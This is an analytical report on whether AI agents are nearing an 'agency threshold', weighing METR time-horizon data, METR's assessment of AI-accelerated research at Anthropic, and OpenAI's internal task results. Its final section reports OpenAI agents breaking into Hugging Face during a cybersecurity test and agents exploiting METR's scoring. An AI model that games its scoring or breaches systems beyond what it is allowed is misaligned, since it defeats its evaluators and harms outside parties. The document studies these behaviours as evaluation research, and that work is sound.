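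Few believers have done this. In 2023, a commenter on Benson-Tilsen's *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* asked him whether there was a specific thing that language models wouldn't be able to do soon, but that would make him expect AGI much earlier if one did it within three years. He replied that meeting people's standard for "specific" seemed frustrating. Demski later also asked him for concrete predictions, and suggested testing how well models pick up new analogies.

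Thane Ruthenis gave numbers but no task length. In a September 2025 comment on Zvi's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*, Ruthenis called rapid progress indisputable and put the chance that language models lead to a transformative technology or something more extreme at about 20%, but was also "more sure of LLMs not scaling to AGI than ever". By then, METR's best measured horizon had grown about 60-fold since GPT-4. Ruthenis may have had good reasons from other evidence, but longer horizons evidently did not weaken that belief.

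Some of these views are testable. Byrnes predicts that language models will never found a company and build it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help, and a single success would prove him wrong. In 2025, he also expected that we would find out "quite soon" whether language models can reach superintelligence. His claim that a new kind of AI would cross the gap within two years can be tested only once that AI exists, which might be too late for the answer to be useful.

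Forecasts with dates are another test. Benson-Tilsen gave a chance of less than 4% that the leading companies' current work would lead to AGI by 2030, and cited Demski's probability of AGI by then as 60%. AGI from that work by 2030 would favour Demski's forecast by at least 15 to 1, while no AGI by then would favour Benson-Tilsen's by about 2.4 to 1. Demski has also said that a lack of dramatic progress by then would be some evidence against deep learning as the route to superintelligence. Either result would shift the odds more than smooth growth to 16 hours does in the illustration, where it favours the absence of a threshold by about 2 to 1.

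## What a threshold would look like in the data

People who disagree about where a threshold lies could agree in advance on which results would change their minds. Each version of the threshold claim predicts a different horizon curve. An agent that had crossed a threshold should also differ from earlier agents in ways that the 50% horizon does not measure.

### The curve each version predicts

The best public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, may now be able to complete tasks that take a person about a work week. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays this from a report by The Information on METR's November update. The same report says that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

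In the illustrative table below, the 50% horizon starts at one 40-hour week and doubles every four months, to keep the numbers round. A new ability arrives in month 20. In the stall-then-jump column, agents need this ability for any task longer than four weeks. In the jump-from-trend column, they don't need it, but it multiplies their horizon by eight.

| Month | Stall-then-jump | Jump-from-trend | Unseen-change |
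|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 week | 1 week | 1 week |
| 8 | 4 weeks | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 12 | 4 weeks | 8 weeks | 8 weeks |
| 16 | 4 weeks | 16 weeks | 16 weeks |
| 20 | 32 weeks | 256 weeks | 32 weeks |
| 24 | 64 weeks | 512 weeks | 64 weeks |

In the stall-then-jump version, the first sign is a slowdown. The horizon reaches four weeks in month 8 and stays there for a year. The agents' other skills keep improving during the stall, so in month 20 the horizon jumps eightfold, back to the old trend. Someone who saw only the first and last rows would think growth had been steady.

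A slowdown has other possible causes, including a fall in investment, a shortage of long tasks to train on, and companies holding back their best models. But testers could look for the missing ability before the slowdown begins. An agent with a one-week horizon and a success curve as steep as Claude Opus 4.5's should complete about 23% of eight-week tasks, so it would have about a 4% chance of failing all of a dozen unrelated ones. With the steeper curves typical of METR's 2025 paper, the test would need about 20 tasks. Testers would also have to check that the tasks were possible and that the agent's budget was large enough, since a problem with either would produce the same failures.

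If the threshold appears as a sudden jump from the trend, task horizons would give no warning beforehand. Any warning would have to come from another measure, such as the share of errors that agents repair, if it was already above 90% and still rising.

In the unseen-change version, the task horizon stays on its trend, so testers would have to detect the change by studying what agents try to achieve. For example, they could give agents the same task under different instructions and check whether the agents pursue the same outcome each time.

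### Signs of a threshold and their rival explanations

The most obvious sign of a threshold would be a single model with a task horizon several doublings above the trend. But the improvement might come from the scaffold, the software around the model. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks much of the recent progress probably came from tools such as code interpreters and automatic checking. Testers could separate the two explanations by running the new model with the old scaffold and the old model with the new scaffold.

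A long leap in the horizon might also require little extra ability, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading horizons alongside a plot of each task's human time against its estimated difficulty for AI, especially as suites grow to include longer tasks. If the tasks within a leap's range were about equally difficult, the leap would be less impressive than it looked. The same plot could support the stall-then-jump version, because tasks that needed a missing ability would be far more difficult than their length suggested.

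A change in the gap between the 80% and 50% horizons could also be a sign of a threshold, whether the gap narrows or widens. During a stall, agents would keep getting better at tasks shorter than four weeks, so the 80% horizon would move closer to the 50% horizon and the success curve would become steeper. In the illustration, if the curve starts with Opus 4.5's steepness, the 80% horizon would rise from about 15 hours in month 8 to three weeks just before the leap. After the leap, the curve might flatten, because agents that could stay on course would do long tasks nearly as well as short ones. If agents only repaired more of their errors at every task length, both horizons would grow by the same factor and the gap would not change.

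More careful training can also make a curve steeper, and METR's own curves became steeper when it corrected its software in March. Careless failures on easy tasks and errors in the human completion times make a curve flatter. Nguyen and Fithian's baseline assumes the same steepness for every model, so a chart based on it cannot show a change in the ratio between the two horizons.

A shared ability could also show up as sudden success on many unrelated long tasks. On a suite like Time Horizon 1.1, an eightfold jump in time horizon means completing about 41 more tasks. Steady progress at a four-month doubling time would add about 20 in six months, so the number of new successes should exceed what the trend predicts. The successes should also come from many different task families. Even then, the common cause could be a larger budget for each run or better memory for long texts.

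Companies could test this more directly by saving copies of a model during training and running the same long tasks on each copy. If the tasks depend on one shared ability, the model should start succeeding at many of them between one copy and the next. Separate skills should appear at different points in training, even if the model has all of them by the time the company releases it.

Falling hazard rates would suggest that agents settle into a task and recover from early mistakes. In the test Zhao applied to repeated runs, a shift clearly below one doubling counts against a falling hazard, but a larger shift does not prove that the hazard falls throughout a task.

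Ordinary features of the data can also inflate the measured shift. In Zhao's examples, the true shift is exactly one doubling, but the measured shift is 1.14 doublings if testers rerun the harder long tasks more often, and 1.69 if they drop the tasks that every model or no model solves. Random errors in the recorded human times add another 6–11%.

The last sign is an equal gain in work the model was not trained on. A general ability to pursue goals should help with all kinds of long tasks. By contrast, Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, and that it is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. If a new model improved as much at choosing research directions as at coding, training on checkable tasks would be a less convincing explanation of its gains.

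Gains should be compared in odds, because the same improvement can look very different in percentage points. Going from 5% to 20% multiplies the odds of success by the same factor as going from 50% to 83%. It also matters whether a figure describes a gain or a level. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. Agents are much better at the first task, but their gains on the two could still be equal.

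Outsiders rarely know what a company trained its model on, so private tasks make better tests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes a trial of six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of employees. Such a trial would also need graded scores to detect a jump, since a model could improve a great deal and still miss the standard.

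### How large a jump would have to be

METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's task horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours, a range of about 3.7 doublings. If errors are roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, a 95% interval is 3.9 standard errors wide, so one standard error is about 0.95 doublings.

Suppose METR announced a jump whenever a model's estimate was more than two standard errors above the trend. Noise alone would set off this rule for about one model in 44. The table gives the chance of catching real jumps, assuming a four-month doubling time:

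| Size of jump | Equivalent progress | Standard errors above trend | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 doubling | 4 months | 1.1 | 17% |
| 2 doublings | 8 months | 2.1 | 54% |
| 3 doublings | 1 year | 3.2 | 88% |
| 4 doublings | 16 months | 4.2 | 99% |

A jump worth a year of progress would usually stand out, but one worth four months would usually be too small to distinguish from noise. The rule also becomes less reliable when people apply it to many models. If 20 models follow a perfectly smooth trend and their errors are independent, there is a 37% chance that at least one will be at least two standard errors above the trend.

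This calculation is only approximate because the interval for Opus 4.6 is lopsided. The estimate of 12 hours is 1.3 doublings above the bottom and 2.5 below the top. The bottom matters most for judging whether a model is above the trend, so METR could detect somewhat smaller jumps than the table suggests.

However, the calculation leaves out some of the uncertainty. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times, as ErnestScribbler did, raises the standard error to about 1.1 doublings. The trend is also uncertain, since METR's doubling times of 131 and 89 days lead to predictions that differ by 1.3 doublings after a year. A model could therefore be well above one reasonable trend line and close to another.

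Later models can help confirm a smaller jump. If four models in a row are one doubling above the old line, and their errors are independent, the standard error of their average is half that of a single model. But METR tests them all on the same tasks, so averaging does not remove the error they share. Waiting for more models also takes time, and a brief period of fast growth could put them as far above the old line as a sudden jump would.

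### What delays detection, and how to shorten the delay

The longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 take people about 30 hours, only 1.3 doublings above Opus 4.6's estimated horizon. If the next model had jumped to 96 hours, it would have completed nearly every task, and METR could have put only a rough lower limit on its horizon. Even without a jump, horizons doubling every four months would have reached the 30-hour ceiling within about five months. After that, METR could hardly have used the suite to tell whether a model had jumped.

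Marcus observes that the suite still has plenty of difficult tasks if testers require 80% or 95% success. If the fitted curve stayed as steep as Opus 4.5's, the 80% horizon would reach 30 hours about 14 months after the 50% horizon, so the 80% horizon could reveal a jump for longer. But it is also more sensitive than the 50% horizon to the curve's shape and to faulty tasks.

Adding long tasks is a more direct solution. The long tasks that METR added in Time Horizon 1.1 narrowed the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 from 3.5 doublings to 2.1. If the standard error for the newest models were half a doubling, a jump equal to four months of progress would be as easy to detect as an eight-month jump is now.

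Timing people on such tasks is expensive. Lee reports that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. One attempt at each of 31 such tasks would cost about $250,000, before allowing for failed attempts. Lee also doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers, because many would have to leave their jobs for weeks. Rough estimates of task length might be enough for the dozen-task test, which only requires tasks clearly longer than the suspected threshold.

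Testers could also, as Zhao suggests, give agents longer and longer opening portions of the same task, run each portion repeatedly, and plant errors in some runs. If an agent succeeded on the first two hours but failed on the first eight, the extra length would be a more likely cause than a different kind of work. The planted errors would show whether the agent could recover and whether early mistakes made later ones more likely.

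Tasks with no fixed end also avoid the ceiling. METR's "expenditure horizon", described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, is the budget at which an AI agent and a human achieve the same improvement. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People needed about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models, each allowed to spend up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300.

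METR had already seen agents do well on small budgets and then fall behind people as budgets grew. If agents fall behind because they cannot pursue a goal for long enough, crossing an agency threshold should let them keep improving as they spend more. A graded score would show partial progress towards this, which a pass mark can hide. But the human costs are very uncertain, and a single contest cannot show that the gain is general.

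Release timing also adds delay. METR's results page covers public models, and METR warns that it may take some time to measure a new model or may skip it. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the original chart ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026. The updated version came out more than six months later, long enough for about one and a half doublings at the four-month rate.

Gaps between releases also make a sudden jump hard to distinguish from fast growth. If two models come out six months apart, a one-doubling jump on top of the usual trend produces the same two data points as six months of growth at 1.7 times the usual rate. A change in release policy can create an apparent jump. If a company usually releases models six months after finishing them but releases the next one after two, that model will be about one doubling above the trend, even though progress inside the company has not changed.

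Unreleased models could fill in these gaps. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* says that METR's study of Anthropic used test scores for three internal models stronger than any public one. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate of the speed-up, 1.9 times, was higher than Anthropic's published figure of 1.7 because it included unreleased models.

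Access to internal models does not guarantee that the public will hear about a jump. METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the main conclusions about risk but omits most of the key evidence, which Anthropic redacted. Regular access, with an advance agreement to publish internal models' horizons, would shorten the delay and let outsiders check the size of a jump.

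A new suite also needs results from older models, so that there is a trend to compare newer models with. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others. Companies could keep old models available to testers.

Finally, researchers could set their trend line before they see the new results. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) fits a trend to models released before a chosen date and compares its predictions with later models, so the later results can't affect the trend. But it leaves out models with 50% horizons above 16 hours, METR's limit for reliable estimates. That would exclude a model that had jumped past the limit, so a test for a threshold should instead count it as having a horizon of at least 16 hours.

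## Whether recent speed-ups and results on real work look like a threshold

Time horizons began growing much faster in 2024, and Anthropic's models have apparently improved about twice as fast since October 2025. Both speed-ups have explanations that don't involve agents' skills combining, though either might be taken for an agency threshold. AI companies have also begun to publish how well agents perform on the companies' own research, which offers a check on METR's chart.

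### The faster growth since 2024

The usual explanation for the 2024 speed-up is a new way of training. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, came out that December. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and companies train them by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, describe the gains that followed in 2025. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions from more than 100 fields, rose from about 5% to 25%. Scores rose from about 10% to 25% on FrontierMath, where problems take experts hours or days, and from about 75% to 85% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Most of these gains came without larger training runs.

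These are gains of 6.3-fold, 3-fold and 1.9-fold in the odds. The improvement was broad but uneven, and Bengio and his colleagues describe it as most striking where answers are easy to verify.

Reinforcement learning on whole tasks rewards an agent for finishing them, so it could teach planning, checking and persistence together. This comes closer than any other development since 2019 to what believers in an agency threshold describe, and o1 repeated failed actions much less often than GPT-4. But the task horizon grew over several models, and poor planning accounted for about as many of o1's failures as of GPT-4's. A general ability to pursue goals should also help on tasks where no program can check the answer, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

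METR's way of measuring horizons explains a little of the speed-up. For models released since 2024, the doubling time is 109 days on the original task suite and 89 days on the larger one. Difficulty changes little between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but this explains less of the speed-up than it seems to, because METR's chart mostly tracks ability, which also began improving faster.

Noise could account for more of the speed-up. METR estimated GPT-4o's horizon at 5 minutes, with an interval from 3 to 10. If the true value was 10, the horizon grew sixfold over the next nine months instead of twelvefold. Doubling every 131 days would have produced about fourfold growth, so the fast period would be only half a doubling above the trend.

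### Claude Mythos Preview

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, the forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that the model had "broken" the graph. Marcus replied that METR had run out of hard tasks only in software, and only at the 50% success level, which is a low bar. He also cited a chart by the writer Ramez Naam that shows Mythos close to the trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a broader measure.

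Mythos's 80% horizon allows a rough check, since it was still well within the range of METR's tasks. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* puts it at 4 hours. Claude Opus 4.6's was a little over an hour in February, so the horizon grew by nearly two doublings in about three months. The 131-day trend accounts for 0.7 of a doubling over that period, which leaves Mythos a little over one doubling above the trend. With an interval as wide as Opus 4.6's, a jump of that size would be distinguishable from noise only about one time in six.

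A similar scare had occurred three months earlier. Lee notes that METR first estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at twice that of GPT-5.2, the previous leader, which had come out two months before. METR's David Rein wrote on Twitter that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". METR later lowered the estimate by a sixth when it corrected its software, and on the private tasks alone the model was slightly below the trend.

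Marcus predicted that Mythos would score below 20%, and perhaps below 10%, on the Remote Labor Index, which measures the share of online jobs an AI can do. The result could help settle whether Mythos crossed an agency threshold, because a model that had crossed one should do much better than its predecessors on such work. A low score would not rule out a smaller improvement in planning, because those jobs require many other skills.

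### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most important evidence for a recent speed-up is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR wanted to know whether the company's progress had accelerated, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it.

During its 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently Anthropic trains its models, staff numbers, and spending on agents. It also interviewed about 15 key staff. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR as saying that its full report was about 100 pages before Anthropic's redactions, and that Anthropic had withheld information in a few cases because it was too sensitive.

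The main public result comes from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training the three unreleased models in the data between July and October.

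METR's overall judgement also draws on the redacted evidence. Most of the staff on the project think that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Rodriguez reports that METR nearly always got a figure of about two when it repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, with other benchmarks, and with some models left out.

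Naam's rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon allows a rough conversion of this result into horizons. If AECI behaves like ECI, growth at 1.9 times the old rate would cut a doubling time of 131 days to 69. Public models' horizons have not grown that fast. The Information's account of METR's November update gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days. But the strongest models in the AECI data are not public, and other companies' models may not have sped up as much as Anthropic's.

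#### A step or a steeper line

The philosopher Toby Ord reads the same scores differently. As Rodriguez explains, Ord points out that Mythos came from a much bigger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-off gain. Allowing for this, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Suppose the index had been rising by 10 points a year and then rose by 19. Ord would attribute about five of those points to the larger run and would not expect them to recur the following year.

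METR says it is confident that training computation had not begun to grow faster. This does not fully answer Ord, because computation can grow at a steady average rate and still arrive in large steps. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied instead that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part that Anthropic had not redacted. He may be right, but if so, readers have to trust METR's judgement on evidence they can't see.

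Ord's reading is more compatible with an agency threshold than the other, although he does not make that argument. Thane Ruthenis would expect the machinery of general intelligence to come together suddenly during a single large training run. But larger runs also improve many skills at once without any new machinery, so the size of the run does not show whether that machinery formed.

#### How much of it is due to AI

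METR's best guess is that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in research. If progress is twice as fast as before and the causes add up, AI alone would have made it 1.8 times as fast, and the other causes alone would have made it 1.2 times as fast. METR thinks that other causes played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since.

Part of the argument is that the speed-up began in about October 2025, when Claude had become good enough to write code by itself for hours. Staff also described research directions they had found only because they could have Claude try many ideas. Staff using the strongest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice what they had reported for an earlier model a few months before.

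Infobae explains that METR treated these reports as very weak evidence because they came from informal Slack polls that people answered with little effort, and because a faster individual does not make the whole company equally fast. If agents made 55% of the company's work 12 times faster and didn't affect the rest, the work as a whole would go only twice as fast. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, METR (2026) had found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

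In a separate review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was helping. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He also noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

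METR says it might have overestimated the acceleration because AECI consists of tasks with checkable answers, and because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast by comparison. METR might also have underestimated the acceleration, because AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than models' effects in the real world.

The possibility of a slow start matters because Anthropic was behind its rivals for part of that period. Its speed-up looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked this with public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, and ended up convinced by it. But OpenAI measured its own rate of progress in a similar way and found only a small increase, Mother Jones reports. If leading models in general had gained a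 new kind of agency, we might expect a similar change at both companies.

#### Whether rising inputs explain it

Naam reports a rival account from the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis does not determine how much came from AI.

METR's finding on training computation counts against only one version of the rising-inputs explanation, because a company can also spend more on experiments, staff and data. This explanation also overlaps with acceleration by AI, because running agents costs money. At OpenAI, the median researcher's agent use in October was worth $2,400 a day at list prices, 62% more than in September, and the top tenth each used at least $23,000 worth a day. An economist could count this as a rising input, while METR would count its effect as acceleration by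 AI, and neither explanation requires an agency threshold.

### Faster research is different from skills combining

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes how AI could speed up its own development. Models with higher ECI scores do more research work. This increases the total research effort, which also includes computation for experiments, and more effort produces models with still higher scores.

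The assessment made Davidson think that scores are much more strongly linked to research work than he had believed. It also made him doubt that a shortage of computation quickly limits progress, since Anthropic had sped up without computation growing any faster, though he thinks a shortage could still matter later. He also attributes some of the recent progress to reinforcement learning making AI easier to improve, which would have happened even without more research.

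None of these steps requires planning and self-correction to combine into something new. Researchers might make the same kinds of improvement as before, only sooner. The table compares such a speed-up with a sudden jump, starting in both columns from a horizon that doubles every eight months. In one column the doubling time falls to four months, and in the other the horizon jumps 2.8-fold and then returns to its old rate.

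| Months since the change | Horizon after faster research | Horizon after a jump |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 times | 3.1 times |
| 6 | 2.8 times | 4.8 times |
| 12 | 8 times | 8 times |
| 24 | 64 times | 23 times |

The two are equal after a year, and METR's assessment ended about a year after the speed-up began, so the total gain over that year would not distinguish them. Measurements of the models released during the year could, if they were precise enough, and another year of data certainly would.

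Faster research and a threshold should also produce models with different strengths. If research merely got faster, a model from late 2026 should have much the same strengths as one that slower research would have produced a year or two later. If skills had combined, the model should do better on tasks that need planning and recovery from mistakes than its general score predicts. AECI combines many benchmarks into one number, so it can't show whether this happened.

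A gradual improvement can also start the loop suddenly, because people begin to delegate work only when it saves time. Suppose a job takes a researcher four hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes one. If the researcher has to do the job anyway when the attempt fails, delegating saves time only when the agent succeeds more than a quarter of the time. An agent that improves from 23% to 46% goes from adding about five minutes to each job to saving about 50. The rate of research could change noticeably at that point, even though the agent improved gradually.

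This is a threshold in how useful agents are. It could explain why the speed-up began when Claude could write code for hours without help, even if that ability had been growing steadily. Faster research could still bring an agency threshold closer, because agents would reach any given task length sooner.

### Work that depends on judgement

In METR's 20 November update by Kinniment and colleagues, models did not design any evaluation that METR's staff considered useful, and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

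This result is some evidence against a general leap in ability. An agent that could pursue any goal as well as it writes software should sometimes produce a useful evaluation. But the result measures ability at only one point, and a threshold would appear as an unusually large gain over time. Until METR has run the task on several generations of models, we can't tell from a score of zero whether agents are improving slowly or not at all. It would also help to know how many human designs the same staff would reject.

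Newsroom America quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work. He thought much more research was needed.

For its expenditure horizon, METR used a public contest in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The contest offers a finer scale because it measures how much an agent improves on an existing record. The Decoder reports that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle be added to the project, although many were not very original.

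Only the later models made any gains. This could be the start of a new ability, or a steady improvement that had previously been too small to measure. The gains are also tiny compared with those of the project's volunteers, who made training more than 20 times faster in about two years.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI and Google

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI gives estimates of how often its agents succeed at the company's own research tasks without help. Unlike METR's suite, these are tasks that arise in the course of the work. The estimates for longer tasks rose considerably between March and October 2026:

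| Length of task for a person | March | October | Odds of success multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 2.9 |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 3.6 |

Success also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at launching training runs only 35% of the time, but were much better at monitoring them. OpenAI calls the benefits "jagged" and says people are still a core part of its research.

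Google has published a similar chart, though only for a single period. Naam calculates from these data that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. OpenAI's figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. Horizons estimated from ECI scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than it would have on METR's trend.

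Naam is right that people shouldn't read METR's horizons as the length of job they can safely hand over to an agent. But for several reasons, his comparison is weaker evidence against the trend than it looks.

METR times capable newcomers, while a company's researchers already know the project. Naam acknowledges that an expert might be up to ten times faster than the people METR timed. If OpenAI's and Google's task lengths reflect expert times, dividing the gaps by ten leaves factors of 3.3 and 4.1. That is about two doublings, or eight months of progress if task horizons double every four months. Kwa and colleagues' own comparison put the difference in speed at 5 to 18 times, so the remaining gap could be larger or smaller.

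The ECI-based horizons are also estimates. They extend a relationship between ECI and horizons that holds for the models METR measured to stronger ones. The tasks in a company's records can change as agents get better. If researchers give better agents vaguer or more ambitious jobs, success rates will rise more slowly than ability. OpenAI also changed its method between its September and November reports.

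The choice of success rate matters even more. METR's logistic formula gives a rough horizon from the two rows of OpenAI's table, if we take the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours:

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Steepness (b) | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is between METR's long-run rate and its more recent one. The 80% horizon hardly changed. The slow growth Naam reports at 80% and the fast growth METR reports at 50% could therefore both be right. These estimates are very rough because they come from two points at each date and the 80% horizons lie far outside the range of the data. They also omit Naam's adjustment, so the agreement with his 16 minutes is partly luck.

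The flatter curve resembles one possible sign of a threshold, because the odds of success rose more on longer tasks. We would expect this if agents had become better at staying on course, but also if careless failures on short tasks had persisted or if researchers had begun to give agents clearer instructions for long jobs. Crossing a threshold should have caused an abrupt change, but Naam's month-by-month comparison showed slow growth after June.

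### How realistic METR's tasks are

OpenAI's records also matter because critics doubt that METR's suite measures the right thing. Witkin bases his case on five differences between the tasks and real work, all of which Kwa and colleagues had listed themselves: a program scores every task, agents don't have to deal with other agents, resources are seldom limited, a single mistake rarely has serious consequences, and the environment hardly changes unless the agent changes it. He points out that no model in the 2025 paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and thinks METR should have made this its main result.

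Several of these differences would make a threshold harder to see. An agent that rarely recovers from mistakes can still do well where mistakes do little harm, and one that can't revise its plans can do well where nothing changes. A sudden improvement in either ability might therefore lengthen METR's horizons only slightly but make a much larger difference in real work.

Part of METR's answer to the problem of realism is in the original paper, where Kwa and colleagues found that success on messier tasks had risen about as fast as on cleaner ones. This is better evidence for the growth rate than for any particular horizon, and it covers only tasks no messier than METR's. The open-ended tasks in the November update are messier, and the poor results on them suggest that Witkin's concern was justified.

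Witkin also argues that models may have seen some of the answers. About a third of all HCAST tasks have public solutions. Of the 35 task families he could identify in METR's benchmark, 11 have public solutions, and another 10 have public tasks. But excluding all the public tasks changed most models' horizons only slightly, except for Opus 4.6's. Memorised answers are therefore unlikely to explain the whole trend, though they could distort an individual model's result.

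His remaining objection is about the people METR timed. Each task had only about three successful attempts, and many participants came from METR staff's professional networks. METR also paid them by the hour, so they could earn more by working slowly.

The bonuses partly offset this incentive. On a task that took four hours on average, someone earning $50 an hour would receive $100 for completing it and another $200 for being the fastest. An extra hour of work would bring in only $50, so people with a good chance of being fastest had a strong reason to hurry, and the others had a weaker one. If people did work too slowly, METR's horizons are too long. That would change the slope of the trend only if they slowed down more on long tasks than on short ones, and it could create a false jump only if the slowdown began at a particular task length.

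### The signs one by one

Some of the signs that would accompany a threshold have appeared in weak or ambiguous form:

| Sign | Seen by late November 2026? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A stall followed by a leap | Loosely | Slow growth until May 2024, then twelvefold growth in nine months, spread over several models |
| One model several doublings above the trend | No | Mythos was little more than one doubling above it at 80% success, and its 50% horizon is too long for the suite |
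| Sudden success on many unrelated long tasks | Not up to Opus 4.6 | Only a few research engineering tasks improved together |
| A change in the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons | Yes, but ambiguous | The gap was wider for Opus 4.5, and apparently widened in OpenAI's work |
| Agents repairing more of their errors | In one comparison | The share rose from 46% to 66% between two versions of Claude |
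| A hazard rate that falls during a task | No clear evidence | Zhao found none in METR's repeated runs |
| Equal gains on work that is hard to score | Not measured | METR's judgement tasks so far give levels, not gains |
| The same leap with an older scaffold | Not measured | Nobody has published such a comparison for Mythos |
| Many long tasks improving between saved copies of a model | Not measured | Only the companies have the copies |
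| A change in the goals agents pursue | Not measured over time | Incidents show unwanted goals, but not when they began |

METR has looked mostly for the first two signs, which concern the shape of the curve. Most of the tests that could distinguish a new ability from better tools or faster research have not been run. For Mythos, the easiest such test would be to run the model with an older scaffold, which would also test Marcus's claim that much of the progress comes from tools.

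The last row is the hardest to interpret. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Mother Jones cites the attack as an example of models putting a good score ahead of what their designers wanted. No time horizon would show this kind of goal pursuit, so the attack bears on the unseen-change version of the threshold claim. But METR had already been finding agents that exploited its scoring for some time. The attack might reflect an old tendency in more capable agents, or a real change in how persistently they pursue a goal. To find out, researchers would have to give successive models the same opportunities to cheat and record how often they try and how long they keep trying after hitting an obstacle.
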